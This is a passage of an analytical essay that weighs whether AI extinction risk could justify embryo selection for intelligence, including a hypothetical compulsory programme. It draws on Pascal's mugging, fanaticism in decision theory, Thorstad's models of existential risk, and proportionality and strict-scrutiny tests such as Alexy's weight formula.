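The worst result considered so far is that enhancement achieves nothing, but the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear that it could make a catastrophe more likely. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, a column by the science journalist Ronald Bailey, quotes their argument that the growth of knowledge makes it ever easier for a few malicious people to kill everyone. Cognitive enhancement would accelerate that growth. Although Savulescu also argues that parents have reason to select embryos for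 intelligence, he and Persson therefore call for research into making people more altruistic. They think such moral enhancement should be compulsory once it is safe and effective.

Bailey replies that people have become more peaceful as knowledge has grown. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. Murders in England fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times, and the average number of international wars under way in a year fell from six in the 1950s to less than one by the new millennium. These figures undermine the claim that morality never keeps up with knowledge, but murder rates measure how often ordinary people kill. Persson and Savulescu are worried about one person with a weapon that can kill everybody, and a peaceful majority gives little protection against that.

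Their examples are nuclear and biological weapons. For AI, Benson-Tilsen himself makes the most detailed case against enhancement, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He does not believe all the arguments he lists, but says some give him real pause. He assumes that anyone could use the technology, since restricting it to well-meaning people would be unfair and probably impossible. Many enhanced children would then pursue money and prestige, as gifted people do now, and AI companies would recruit them. If they grew up as an unusually close group, they might also make the same mistakes about AI, and other people might trust them too much.

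He also thinks extra intelligence may help those who build AI more than those who try to make it safe. Developers can run many experiments at once, quickly see what works and combine one another's ideas. Alignment researchers cannot yet study the machines that worry them, and have to work through problems one after another. Their work also depends more on patience and judgement, which IQ tests do not measure well. Political limits on AI depend more on persuasion and negotiation than on brilliant ideas, so enhancement might not speed them up at all.

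The calculations above leave out this danger because they assume that AGI without a rescue means certain catastrophe. If everyone is going to die anyway, enhanced people can hardly make matters worse. But suppose catastrophe has a 10% probability. If enhanced people would avert 3% of catastrophes, they lower the risk by 0.3 points. If they would also cause a catastrophe in 0.4% of the futures that would otherwise have been safe, they raise it by 0.36 points, so their overall effect is harmful. A person who thinks catastrophe unlikely therefore has more reason to worry about backfire, because she assigns more probability to good futures that enhancement could spoil.

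### Benson-Tilsen's replies

His shortest reply is the reversal test from *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which he credits to a paper by Bostrom. He uses it to ask opponents of enhancement whether less intelligence would be safer and, if not, why the present level would happen to be best.

Persson and Savulescu could accept that less intelligence would have been safer, since they already regret the growth of knowledge by ordinary means. A species that could not understand calculus would never have built AI. Benson-Tilsen has a better case if the question is about people today, because AI companies already have powerful systems, and a sudden fall in intelligence would leave those systems in less capable hands. But he also points out that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them. That would answer the test by explaining why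 the present level is the safest in the short term. The test shifts some of the burden of proof to opponents of enhancement, but it does not show how large the benefit would be.

In a second reply, Benson-Tilsen argues that people trying to make AGI safe need extra intelligence more than people trying to develop it. Developers can learn from repeated failures, while safety researchers may get only one attempt and so have to rely on theory. Developers could still make better use of the extra intelligence, which he also worries about. Whether enhanced people would avert the catastrophe depends on which kind of work speeds up more, and neither point shows which would.

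He also hopes that more intelligent developers would understand that they were building something lethal and stop. Even if some did not stop, warnings about AGI from a large number of obviously brilliant people would make it harder for the rest to dismiss the danger. He grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves. Millions of people with an IQ above 145 are not working on AI risk, which suggests that intelligence alone does not make people act on it.

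One objection is that society steers gifted people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that this is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. But this answer assumes that enough enhanced people would work on fixing society before the others finished building AGI.

Whether enhancement helps or harms may depend on how much it raises intelligence. According to Benson-Tilsen's own list of dangers, AI developers benefit from more people who are somewhat more intelligent, while alignment benefits mainly from people who are extremely intelligent. Selecting among ten embryos adds only about 7 IQ points even by the seller's figures, so it would produce capable engineers far more often than supergeniuses. If Benson-Tilsen is right, the form of enhancement parents can already buy is the least likely to reduce the risk from AI and might slightly increase it.

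## Small probabilities of very large losses

If extinction would kill eight billion people, and forcing Clara to give birth is as bad as 1,000 deaths, the state can justify forcing her by lowering the risk of extinction by only one in eight million. Many people will suspect that an argument is flawed if it lets such a small probability justify so much. Philosophers often discuss this suspicion using a story about a robbery.

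### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. His victim, Pascal, wants to maximise his expected number of happy days, and thinks 2,000 of them are exactly twice as good as 1,000. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he would keep any promise he made, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On Pascal's own figures the deal is worth 100 days and costs one, so he hands over the wallet. (Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, so the best-known proponent of the argument from AI risk knows it well.)

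Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less credible, and lower the probability he assigns to them fast enough to offset the larger prize. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, grant that the mathematics works but find the reply ad hoc, because Pascal's only reason for choosing that rate is to keep his wallet.

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is better than a given sure good if the prize is large enough. It applies to losses too, so a fanatic would accept any certain loss to remove a tiny chance of a large enough one. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be is a fanatic in this sense.

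### The case for fanaticism and the case against

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for a form of fanaticism. Suppose a charity can either give an extra year of life to one person picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them an extra year and a day.

1. If one option gives each person a better prospect than another does, it is the better option.
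2. The first option gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of an extra year, and the second gives each a one-in-a-million chance of a year and a day.
3. So the second option is better, although it will almost certainly help nobody.
4. Picking the person at random does not change how good the extra year is, so the gamble is also better than giving a year to one particular person for certain.

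With a larger population, the same steps favour a one-in-a-trillion chance. According to the encyclopedia, this falls short of full fanaticism. For example, someone who cares about average welfare and thinks there is a limit to how well any one life can go could accept every step without accepting full fanaticism, which needs a further premise, such as that adding enough good lives can make up for any loss.

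The argument also does little to justify forcing Clara to give birth, because its first premise requires everyone's prospects to improve. Clara would certainly bear the pregnancy, while her chance of dying in a catastrophe would fall by one in eight million, so she could accept all four steps of the argument and still object.

The case against fanaticism starts from the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A fanatic who maximises expected value must therefore prefer a ticket for the gamble to any prize it could win. If she has to choose between tickets to two separate games, she has no reason to prefer either. But she knows before the draw that, whatever the first ticket wins, she will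 wish she had the second instead. According to the encyclopedia, such a person will sometimes pay to avoid information, or make a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than another she could have made.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that similar gambles cause trouble for every fanatical theory, not just for expected value, but that rejecting fanaticism causes problems too. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then keeps offering swaps that multiply the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. The extra risk is trivial each time, so she accepts every swap. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night. To avoid this result, she must either refuse a slightly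 riskier ticket at some point, however much larger its prize, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

### Ignoring the probability or limiting the value

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith has defended a version of this, and Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends it whatever the stakes. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than one in a million. An AI catastrophe could begin on any of thousands of days and in many different ways, and each exact version may fall below that threshold. An official would then ignore the risk if he listed the versions separately, but not if he counted them as a single outcome. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) describes lotteries made up entirely of unlikely outcomes, none of which anyone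 should ignore.

Small risks also accumulate. If driving without a seat belt adds a one-in-a-million chance of death to each trip, a driver who goes without one on 10,000 trips adds a risk of about 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, treats wearing a seat belt as a general commitment to reducing that overall risk. On this view, the good sense of wearing seat belts does not show that people should make arbitrary sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of something enormous.

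Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes, except to break ties. This prevents an official from excluding a risk by dividing it up. But near the cut-off, the rule favours a chance of creating one life over a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives when the second chance is only a few trillionths of a percent lower.

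Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more modest reason to ignore tiny probabilities. Evidence is often too imprecise to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and people then sometimes have good reason to round it down to zero. This defence fits the claim about Clara, because nobody can measure one child's effect on the risk that precisely.

The other way to refuse the mugger is to set an upper limit on value, like the one that can protect rights when a disaster is uncertain. Such a limit is hard to defend for lives. A third car is worth less to its owner than the first, but a third person's life is not worth less because a doctor has already saved two.

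Choices near the limit also become strange. Suppose ten billion happy years are almost as good as anything can be. One gamble gives you those years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Beckstead and Thomas show that a person with such a limit can prefer the first gamble, to avoid a possible extra second of misery. The limit can also make the value of our acts depend on places we can't affect, so that the extinction of everyone on Earth would hardly matter if enough good lives existed in distant galaxies.

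### Tiny probabilities and tiny differences

An AI catastrophe is much more likely than the mugger's promise, which is almost certainly false. Even the median superforecaster's estimate is 0.38%, or about one in 260. Advocates can fairly say that their argument doesn't depend on a claim as far-fetched as the mugger's.

However, the risk reduction can be tiny, especially for a single birth. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) distinguishes a small probability from a small change in a moderate probability. A voter whose candidate has a 50% chance of winning can raise that chance very slightly, and Tarsney thinks work on existential risk is similar. But he doubts that this distinction answers the objection. Someone who wouldn't give up a sure good for a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast prize probably also wouldn't give it up to raise the chance of that prize from 50% to 50.0000001%.

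The two ways of refusing the mugger also work less well here. The improved rule would not set aside a 10% probability of extinction, so changing that probability by one in eight million still counts. Tarsney shows more generally that neither that rule nor a limit on value is reliably less fanatical than expected value when an act slightly changes a middling probability. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead hold that making the sacrifice and refusing it are sometimes both rational. On that view, a couple may select an embryo in the faint hope of helping humanity, but a state cannot tell Clara that she is rationally required to make her sacrifice.

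### Votes, vaccines and births

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* defends causes accused of being Pascal's muggings by pointing out that few people think voting is one. Suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 50 million people $100 better off. Her vote is worth $500 to her fellow citizens on average, although it will almost certainly change nothing. She knows how votes produce a winner, and that a vote for her candidate cannot count against him. If all his supporters reasoned that one vote is too small to matter and stayed home, he would lose.

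Vaccination is an even clearer case. If each dose of a vaccine has a one in 10,000 chance of saving a life, a single dose is very unlikely to save anyone, but a million doses will save about 100 people. The total will almost certainly be between 70 and 130.

Vaccines save people from many separate infections, so good and bad luck even out. Luck doesn't even out this way across enhanced births, because extinction is a single event. If each enhanced child lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, a million such children would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth eight million lives on average. Yet there would still be a 99.9% chance that the whole programme made no difference.

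A birth resembles a vote or a vaccination only if enough births together would make a large difference and we know whether each one raises or lowers the risk. If 1,000 researchers would solve alignment and 900 would fail, it would be wrong to treat each researcher's contribution as negligible. Nobody has shown that enhanced people would have such an effect.

It also matters who is choosing. A couple control only one birth, so they are in the position of a single voter. A government controls a whole programme and should judge its total effect, which may be large enough that acting on it couldn't be called a Pascal's mugging. People insure against events less likely than one in a thousand without being considered fanatical. But the government must then count the burdens on every woman the programme affects, not just Clara.

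### What a safer century is worth

Advocates often add the value of all future generations to the eight billion lives now at stake. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that even if humanity never left Earth, 10¹⁶ more people could live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that the calculation treats survival through this century as survival for a billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many writers who stress existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The "small" reduction in Bostrom's calculation is therefore enormous, and most of it would have to come in centuries that people today can hardly influence.

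Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model to show how much the later centuries matter. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives has value *v*. Let *S* be the value of surviving this one. Survival brings *v* and, with probability 1 − *r*, the same value *S* again a century later:

*S* = *v* + (1 − *r*) × *S*, so *S* = *v* / *r*

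Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is:

*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out because a higher *r* means more catastrophes to prevent but a shorter expected future for the people saved, since later centuries are just as dangerous. A programme that prevents one catastrophe in a thousand is worth a thousandth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. If the programme instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. A one-point cut is worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 2%, but only 0.05*v* at 20%.

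Other assumptions give larger values. The table applies Thorstad's formulas to a programme that reduces the risk of catastrophe this century by a thousandth, from 20% to 19.98%.

| Assumption about later centuries | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| Same risk and same value every century | 0.001*v* |
| Value grows in proportion to time | 0.005*v* |
| The programme cuts the risk by a thousandth in every century | 0.005*v* |
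| Value grows with the square of time | 0.045*v* |
| Risk drops to 0.01% after 50 dangerous centuries | 0.001*v* |
| Risk drops to 0.01% after 10 dangerous centuries | 0.27*v* |
| Risk drops to 0.01% after this century | 2.0*v* |

Only an early and lasting fall in risk would make the programme much more valuable. If the risk dropped after this century to one in a million, the programme would be worth 200*v*. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, is probably false. People whose main fear is AI may find it more plausible, since a well-aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from most other dangers. But an advocate who relies on the hypothesis needs a forecast of risk over thousands of centuries as well as a forecast for AI.

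### Counting only people now alive

The case for preventing extinction can rest on the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. The expected number of lives saved then depends on the level of risk, which no longer cancels out. Preventing one catastrophe in a thousand saves 800,000 lives on average if the risk is 10%, but only about 30,000 if it is 0.38%.

These figures are too high for enhancement. Enhanced people could hardly start work before the 2050s, and by the time they achieved anything, many of those now alive would have died of other causes and the rest would have fewer years left to lose. If half were still alive, the figures would halve.

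Even so, the expected number of lives saved can justify spending money on enhancement research. Thorstad cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 400,000 lives would cost $2 billion and saving 15,000 would cost about $75 million. One of Benson-Tilsen's commenters guessed that strong enhancement might take $200 million to $1 billion to develop. If so, the research would save more lives per dollar than bed nets if the risk is 10%, but fewer if the superforecasters are right. Neither result requires fanaticism, though both depend on the invented figure of one catastrophe in a thousand.

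Counting only people alive today also defeats the mugger's argument, because he can no longer keep increasing the number of lives at stake. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of saving all eight billion of them is worth less than a millionth of a life. But a one in eight million chance is still worth 1,000 lives, so counting only people alive today does not protect Clara.

### Equal chances of making things worse

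Hiller and Hasan answer the mugger differently. They argue that Pascal has noticed one remote possibility, that he will get a vast reward for handing over his wallet, but has overlooked others that are just as likely, such as that a second stranger will reward him for refusing. These possibilities cancel out, so he can ignore them all without needing a general rule to ignore small probabilities.

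Some small chances do not cancel out in this way, because there is reason to expect that one effect is more likely than its opposite. Driving a car adds a little greenhouse gas to the air, which could conceivably do some good but is more likely to do harm. Stepping back from an attacker lowers the chance of being hit at every later moment.

Without such a reason, an unlimited concern with remote chances could determine every decision. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the mugger's magic with realistic estimates of how everyday acts, such as Pascal buying the mugger a pint of beer, might affect humanity's future.

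Enhancement could also lead to disaster. A gifted child could grow up to accelerate dangerous AI or design a deadly virus, or an edit that seemed safe could do serious harm generations later. If a one in eight million chance of rescue deserves attention because eight billion lives are at stake, an equal chance of any of these disasters deserves the same attention.

Suppose an official estimates that Clara's child has two chances in eight million of averting extinction and one of causing it. The net reduction in risk is one in eight million, which would be just enough to justify forcing her. If these chances were reversed, the same pregnancy would cause 1,000 more deaths on average, in addition to the wrong of forcing Clara. No evidence could show which pair of estimates is right, so the official can't use either to justify forcing her.

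A one-in-a-billion chance that a couple's child will destroy the world is no reason to stop them choosing an embryo, since the child they would otherwise have had might do it too, and these remote chances cancel out. A large programme is different, because its good and bad effects may both be too likely to dismiss as remote.

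## Proportionality and the least restrictive means

Even if a large enhancement programme would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, it could be unjustified because a gentler policy would lower the risk just as much. Under premise 3 of the argument from AI risk, no gentler policy would do so. Judges often assess claims like this, since governments that limit a right usually say they had no better way to prevent some harm. In many countries, judges assess these claims using a proportionality test.

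### The four steps

UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces the British version of the test to a Canadian case of 1986, *R v Oakes*. In 2013 Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, set it out as four questions, which can be put as follows:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the state have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
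4. Does the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it, outweigh the harm to people's rights?

In Lord Reed's case, the British Treasury had ordered financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The bank estimated that it lost about $25 million a year in revenue, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). Few aims are more important than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but the bank won by five votes to four. InsureReinsure's *Direction against major Iranian bank Bank Mellat ruled unlawful by Supreme Court* (2013) explains that the Treasury had not justified singling out this one bank. Lord Reed dissented, but the majority used almost the same test. They required "an exacting analysis of the factual case" for the measure, as UK Human Rights Blog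 (2013) reports.

A government that ordered women to carry the highest-scoring embryos would easily pass the first step, because no aim is more important than preventing human extinction. The importance of the aim would not help it pass the other three steps. At the fourth, for example, judges would have to weigh how much the order would reduce the risk of catastrophe, not how likely catastrophe is.

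Government measures rarely fail the second step. Robert Alexy, the German legal theorist, explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* that most measures promote their aim at least a little, which is enough to pass. A German law that required falconers to pass a shooting examination did fail. Compulsory selection might also fail, because nobody has shown that enhanced people would lower the risk from AI rather than raise it.

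### Strict scrutiny and Skinner v. Oklahoma

The closest American equivalent is strict scrutiny. In free speech cases, it requires the government to prove that a law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*). In a 2025 case about age checks on pornographic websites, the Supreme Court called strict scrutiny "the most demanding test known to constitutional law", although it applied a milder test to the checks. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes the Court as saying that only one speech restriction had ever passed strict scrutiny.

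Strict scrutiny is demanding, but a law can pass it. Justice Elena Kagan, whose dissent Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* quotes, thought the age checks might pass if Texas had no less restrictive way to protect children. Strict scrutiny, as usually defined, also has no separate balancing step, so forced pregnancies could pass it if they were the only way to prevent extinction. A judge applying the proportionality test would still have to weigh that benefit against the burden on the women.

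The US Supreme Court made early use of strict scrutiny in a case about reproduction, *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma allowed courts to order the sterilisation of anyone convicted three times of felonies "involving moral turpitude". Skinner had stolen chickens and committed two armed robberies. The jury had to decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his general health, and found that it would not. The Court unanimously reversed the order to sterilise him.

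Justice Douglas's main opinion called procreation one of "the basic civil rights of man" and demanded strict scrutiny of how a sterilisation law classifies people. The Court struck down Oklahoma's law because it exempted embezzlers. A stranger who stole more than $20 three times could be sterilised, but a clerk who repeatedly took the same amount from his employer's till could not be. The state had not claimed that thieves pass on criminal traits and embezzlers don't.

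Chief Justice Stone agreed with the result but saw a different fault in the law. No scientist had shown that criminal tendencies are generally heritable, and Skinner had no chance to argue that his own were not. A law that forced Clara to carry the highest-scoring embryo would have a similar fault, because the state could not show that her child would be exceptionally able, let alone help to prevent a catastrophe.

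*Skinner* protects less than its language suggests. It concerned a law that prevented births, not one that forced them. A textbook on Pressbooks notes that the ruling also left standing *Buck v. Bell*, a 1927 decision that allowed Virginia to sterilise institutionalised people it classed as "feeble-minded". Stone accepted that a state may stop people from passing on harmful tendencies after a proper inquiry, so his objection would weaken if genetic prediction improved.

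### When a gentler measure is good enough

The third step, which lawyers call necessity, is the relevant one for premise 3. In Alexy's account, if two measures serve an aim about equally well, the state must choose the one that interferes less with the right. His example is a German ban on sweets made of puffed rice, which shoppers might mistake for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban because labels would have protected shoppers just as well. Replacing the ban with labels made the sellers better off without making anyone else worse off.

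On Alexy's strict reading of the third step, a less restrictive measure doesn't rule out a harsher one if it works less well. Suppose compulsory selection would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points and voluntary selection by 0.09. The compulsory programme passes, and the judge then has to weigh its extra benefit, only 0.01 points, against its extra burden. With eight billion lives at stake and the invented threshold of 1,000 lives for each forced pregnancy, that extra benefit would justify at most 800 forced pregnancies. A government that counted the full 0.10 points as the benefit of compulsion would arrive at 8,000.

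Lord Reed's wording makes it easier to justify requiring the less intrusive measure, because a court could decide that losing a tenth of the benefit does not "unacceptably" compromise the aim. Legal scholars still disagree about whether the state must choose the least intrusive measure or only avoid one that has a less intrusive substitute, according to *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025).

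The European Court of Human Rights is more flexible still. In *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, Lavrysen (2018) says the court has occasionally looked for less restrictive means, and Strasbourg Observers (2013) adds that the court rarely treats necessity as a separate step. One of its judges, Paul Lemmens, wrote in an opinion available on Lexploria that failing to choose a gentler measure counts against a state but is not always decisive. A government that overlooked a gentler alternative to compulsion could therefore lose in a stricter court but still have an argument in this one.

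### Comparing the measures

The table compares seven ways of reducing the risk from AI. The numbers of people working on safety research and regulation come from a rhetorical question in Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ*, so they are rough.

| Measure | Time to effect | Evidence that it lowers AI risk | Rights burdened | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Some now; solving alignment could take decades | Tests on existing systems, but none on a superintelligence | None | Under way; about 3,000 people |
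| Regulation and audits | Months to years | Inspectors can find known faults; no record on existential risk | Developers' commercial freedom | Partial; about 300 people |
| International pause | Immediate if states comply | An AI that nobody builds cannot kill anyone, but a pause might not hold | Developers' freedom to do research and business | Proposed; no agreement in force |
| Enhancement of adults | Decades, in Benson-Tilsen's view | None | None, if volunteers give informed consent | No proven method for large gains |
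| Voluntary embryo selection | Late 2040s at the earliest | None; small gains might help AI developers more | None clearly | On sale; some hundreds of children |
| Subsidised selection | Late 2040s at the earliest | None | Possibly equal respect; bodily integrity if women cannot afford to refuse | An idea in online discussion |
| Compulsory selection | Late 2040s at the earliest | None | Bodily integrity, procreative liberty, equal respect | Hypothetical |

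Compulsory selection restricts rights more than any other option and would work no faster than voluntary selection. It might produce more enhanced children, but nobody has shown that the additional children would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. Evidence for the less restrictive measures is also limited, so a critic cannot prove that any of them would work as well. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Under strict scrutiny the government has it, and it could not show that safety research, regulation and a pause would all be inadequate.

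Part of Benson-Tilsen's argument for enhancement is that so few people work on it. He asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up human intelligence amplification. This is a good question for a donor or someone choosing a career, but it has little bearing on necessity, because neglect can be a reason to fund a measure without being a reason to override anyone's rights.

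Subsidies are hard to rank by restrictiveness. A commenter under *FAQ* worries that expensive enhancement would feel like a requirement of parenthood, so that people who could not afford it would have no children. A subsidy would remove the financial obstacle but could strengthen the expectation that parents use enhancement. Benson-Tilsen wants people to regard enhancement as going beyond a parent's duty, partly to avoid this pressure. A subsidy paid to all prospective parents, whether or not they select, would serve that aim better than one paid only for choosing a high score.

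### Would enhancing adults be faster?

Enhancing adults looks like an obvious alternative, since they can consent and do not need 20 years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen agrees that it would be better if it were faster, but doubts that it would be. Geneticists can learn which variants affect intelligence from the billions of people already alive, whereas a researcher testing a new implant or drug may wait a year for results from one volunteer. Practice also improves test scores, so it is hard to tell whether the treatment worked. Animal experiments can show little except whether the treatment is safe.

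Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility they had in childhood, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it difficult to deliver cells, drugs or electrodes on a large scale. Few customers would pay for such treatments, so researchers could not afford to run many experiments at once. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult methods to take decades.

He makes a good case that adult enhancement has no clear route to large gains, but he is more lenient towards his own method. He thinks genetic enhancement probably needs no full trial in people, because natural variation already provides the data. A commenter replies that scientists have measured small, local effects, and that it would be a grave error to assume these still add up without side effects when one child has them all. Measuring the side effects would take decades too.

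His argument supports government compulsion even less. He is sceptical of methods for enhancing adults "short of a Manhattan Project", and says that if one existed he would probably leave reprogenetics and join it. A government able to run a national programme of forced pregnancies could also fund a project on that scale, so it cannot dismiss adult enhancement as too slow without first trying to speed it up.

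### When measures depend on each other

Benson-Tilsen supports a pause on AI but asks what people would do with the time. If they use it to develop enhancement, the two measures complement each other, and critics cannot reject enhancement by calling the pause a less restrictive substitute.

The table shows the chance that the rescue comes before AGI in the earlier model, where the hazard rate is 10% a year once the pause ends and the rescue comes in year 50, or in year 40 if research goes faster.

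| Length of pause | Safe in year 50 | Safe in year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 years | 12.2% | 34.9% |
| 40 years | 34.9% | 100% |

Faster research alone adds 1 percentage point and a 30-year pause alone adds nearly 12, but together they add about 34. A judge who assessed each measure separately would miss most of the benefit. She should compare whole packages, such as a pause with voluntary selection against a pause with compulsory selection.

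But two measures can work well together without every part of the package being necessary. In this model, a 40-year pause with slower research gives the same 34.9% as a 30-year pause with faster research. If states could maintain the pause for ten more years, and this burdened rights less than whatever sped up the research, the third step would favour the longer pause. Forced pregnancies would not speed up the laboratory work, so the state would have to show what they add to a pause and well-funded research.

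A longer pause also harms other people, such as patients who might wait longer for treatments that AI could have discovered. Alexy notes that the necessity step cannot decide between measures when the less restrictive one harms a third interest. The judge then has to weigh all the harms at the fourth step.

### Alexy's weight formula

Critics object that this weighing is arbitrary and deprives rights of their force. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* says that Alexy answered them first with general rules and later with a formula. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives it in this form:

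weight of the right = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right and the bottom line the competing aim. *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and *I*₂ is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. *W* is the general importance of the right or aim, and *R* is the reliability of the factual claims on each side. If the result is above 1, the right prevails, and if it is below 1, the aim prevails. If it is exactly 1, they tie and the legislature is free to decide.

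Alexy scores *I* as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He scores *R* as 1 if a claim is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. The general importance *W* cancels out if it is the same on both sides.

Forcing Clara to give birth would be a serious interference (4), and it would certainly happen (1). Extinction would be a serious harm (4), but the claim that her pregnancy would help prevent it is at best not evidently false (1/4). The weight of her right is:

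(4 × 1) / (4 × 1/4) = 4

Her right prevails. If the state instead required AI companies to file a short safety report, the interference would be light, and the same weak evidence would produce a tie (1 / 1). Parliament could then choose whether to impose the requirement. The table gives the results for other combinations when the harm is serious.

| Interference with the right | Reliable evidence | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
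|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The table also reflects Alexy's rule that the more serious an interference is, the more certain its factual premises must be. He applies the formula to a German decision that upheld the ban on cannabis. Because the court found the legislature's factual claims only plausible, he infers that it considered the interference with users' liberty moderate at most.

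Even with reliable evidence, a serious interference only ties with a serious harm. The state could then force Clara to give birth, but would not have to. Alexy gives the milder example of a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army officer a "cripple". A lower court awarded the officer damages. The award seriously restricted free expression, but the insult was a serious attack on his dignity, and the constitutional court let the award stand.

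Alexy says the numbers only illustrate judgements that people still have to defend with reasons. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his account fits the German court's decisions only in part, and least well where the court strikes down a law. The example of Clara therefore shows how Alexy's reasoning would apply to her, not how a German court would rule.

### Can the scale represent extinction?

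An advocate of the argument from AI risk can object that a scale ending at 4 is far too short. Alexy considers the health risks of smoking weighty enough to plainly justify requiring printed warnings on tobacco. If those risks score 4, extinction cannot score any higher.

Alexy allows longer scales, including one with nine steps from 1 to 256, but using that scale does not necessarily defeat Clara's right. If forced pregnancy and extinction both score 256, the weight of her right is still 4. If forced pregnancy scores 64 and extinction 256, the result is a tie. Raising the general importance *W* of human survival does not defeat her right either. On Alexy's short scale, even if survival scored 4 for importance and her bodily integrity only 1, the result would be another tie, (4 × 1 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1.

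He resists scales with many more levels because people have to understand a classification before they can justify it, and nobody could understand a harm classed as "seriously slightly moderate". This is a good reason not to divide ordinary harms too finely, but extinction is easy to understand, so the argument gives little reason to refuse it a separate category.

But if the scale has no upper limit, the formula no longer protects Clara. If one forced pregnancy counts as much as 1,000 lives, extinction should score eight million times as high. Even with the lowest reliability score, 1/4, applied to the extinction claim, her right would weigh only one two-millionth as much. It would be fair to ask the advocate to extend the reliability scale too, since a claim can be far less than a quarter as reliable as a certain one. The formula would then match the break-even calculation, and a one in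 eight million chance would again be enough to justify forcing her.

A better solution is to take Alexy's rule about evidence out of the multiplication and apply it first, as a minimum standard that stays the same however large the possible disaster. *Una vez más*, a critique of the formula, argues that his rules limit a decision-maker's discretion and that his arithmetic misrepresents them. Absolutists would still want stronger protection for rights. Alexy can accommodate them by giving a right infinite importance, but an advocate of enhancement could claim the same for human survival, and the formula cannot settle which of them is right.

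### When the state bans selection

A ban on embryo selection limits the freedom of parents who want to select, so the ban has to pass the test. How demanding the test is depends on how far procreative liberty extends. An American court would probably apply strict scrutiny only if it held that the right to procreate includes choosing among embryos. Otherwise the state would need only a rational reason for the ban, which is easy to supply.

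Suppose a government bans intelligence scores because companies exaggerate what they can predict. The aim is important enough and the ban would serve it, but the ban could fail at the third step for the same reason the puffed rice ban did. The government could instead require companies to publish the expected gain and the uncertainty, and fine those that mislead parents. If this protected parents as well as a ban would, it would be the less restrictive means.

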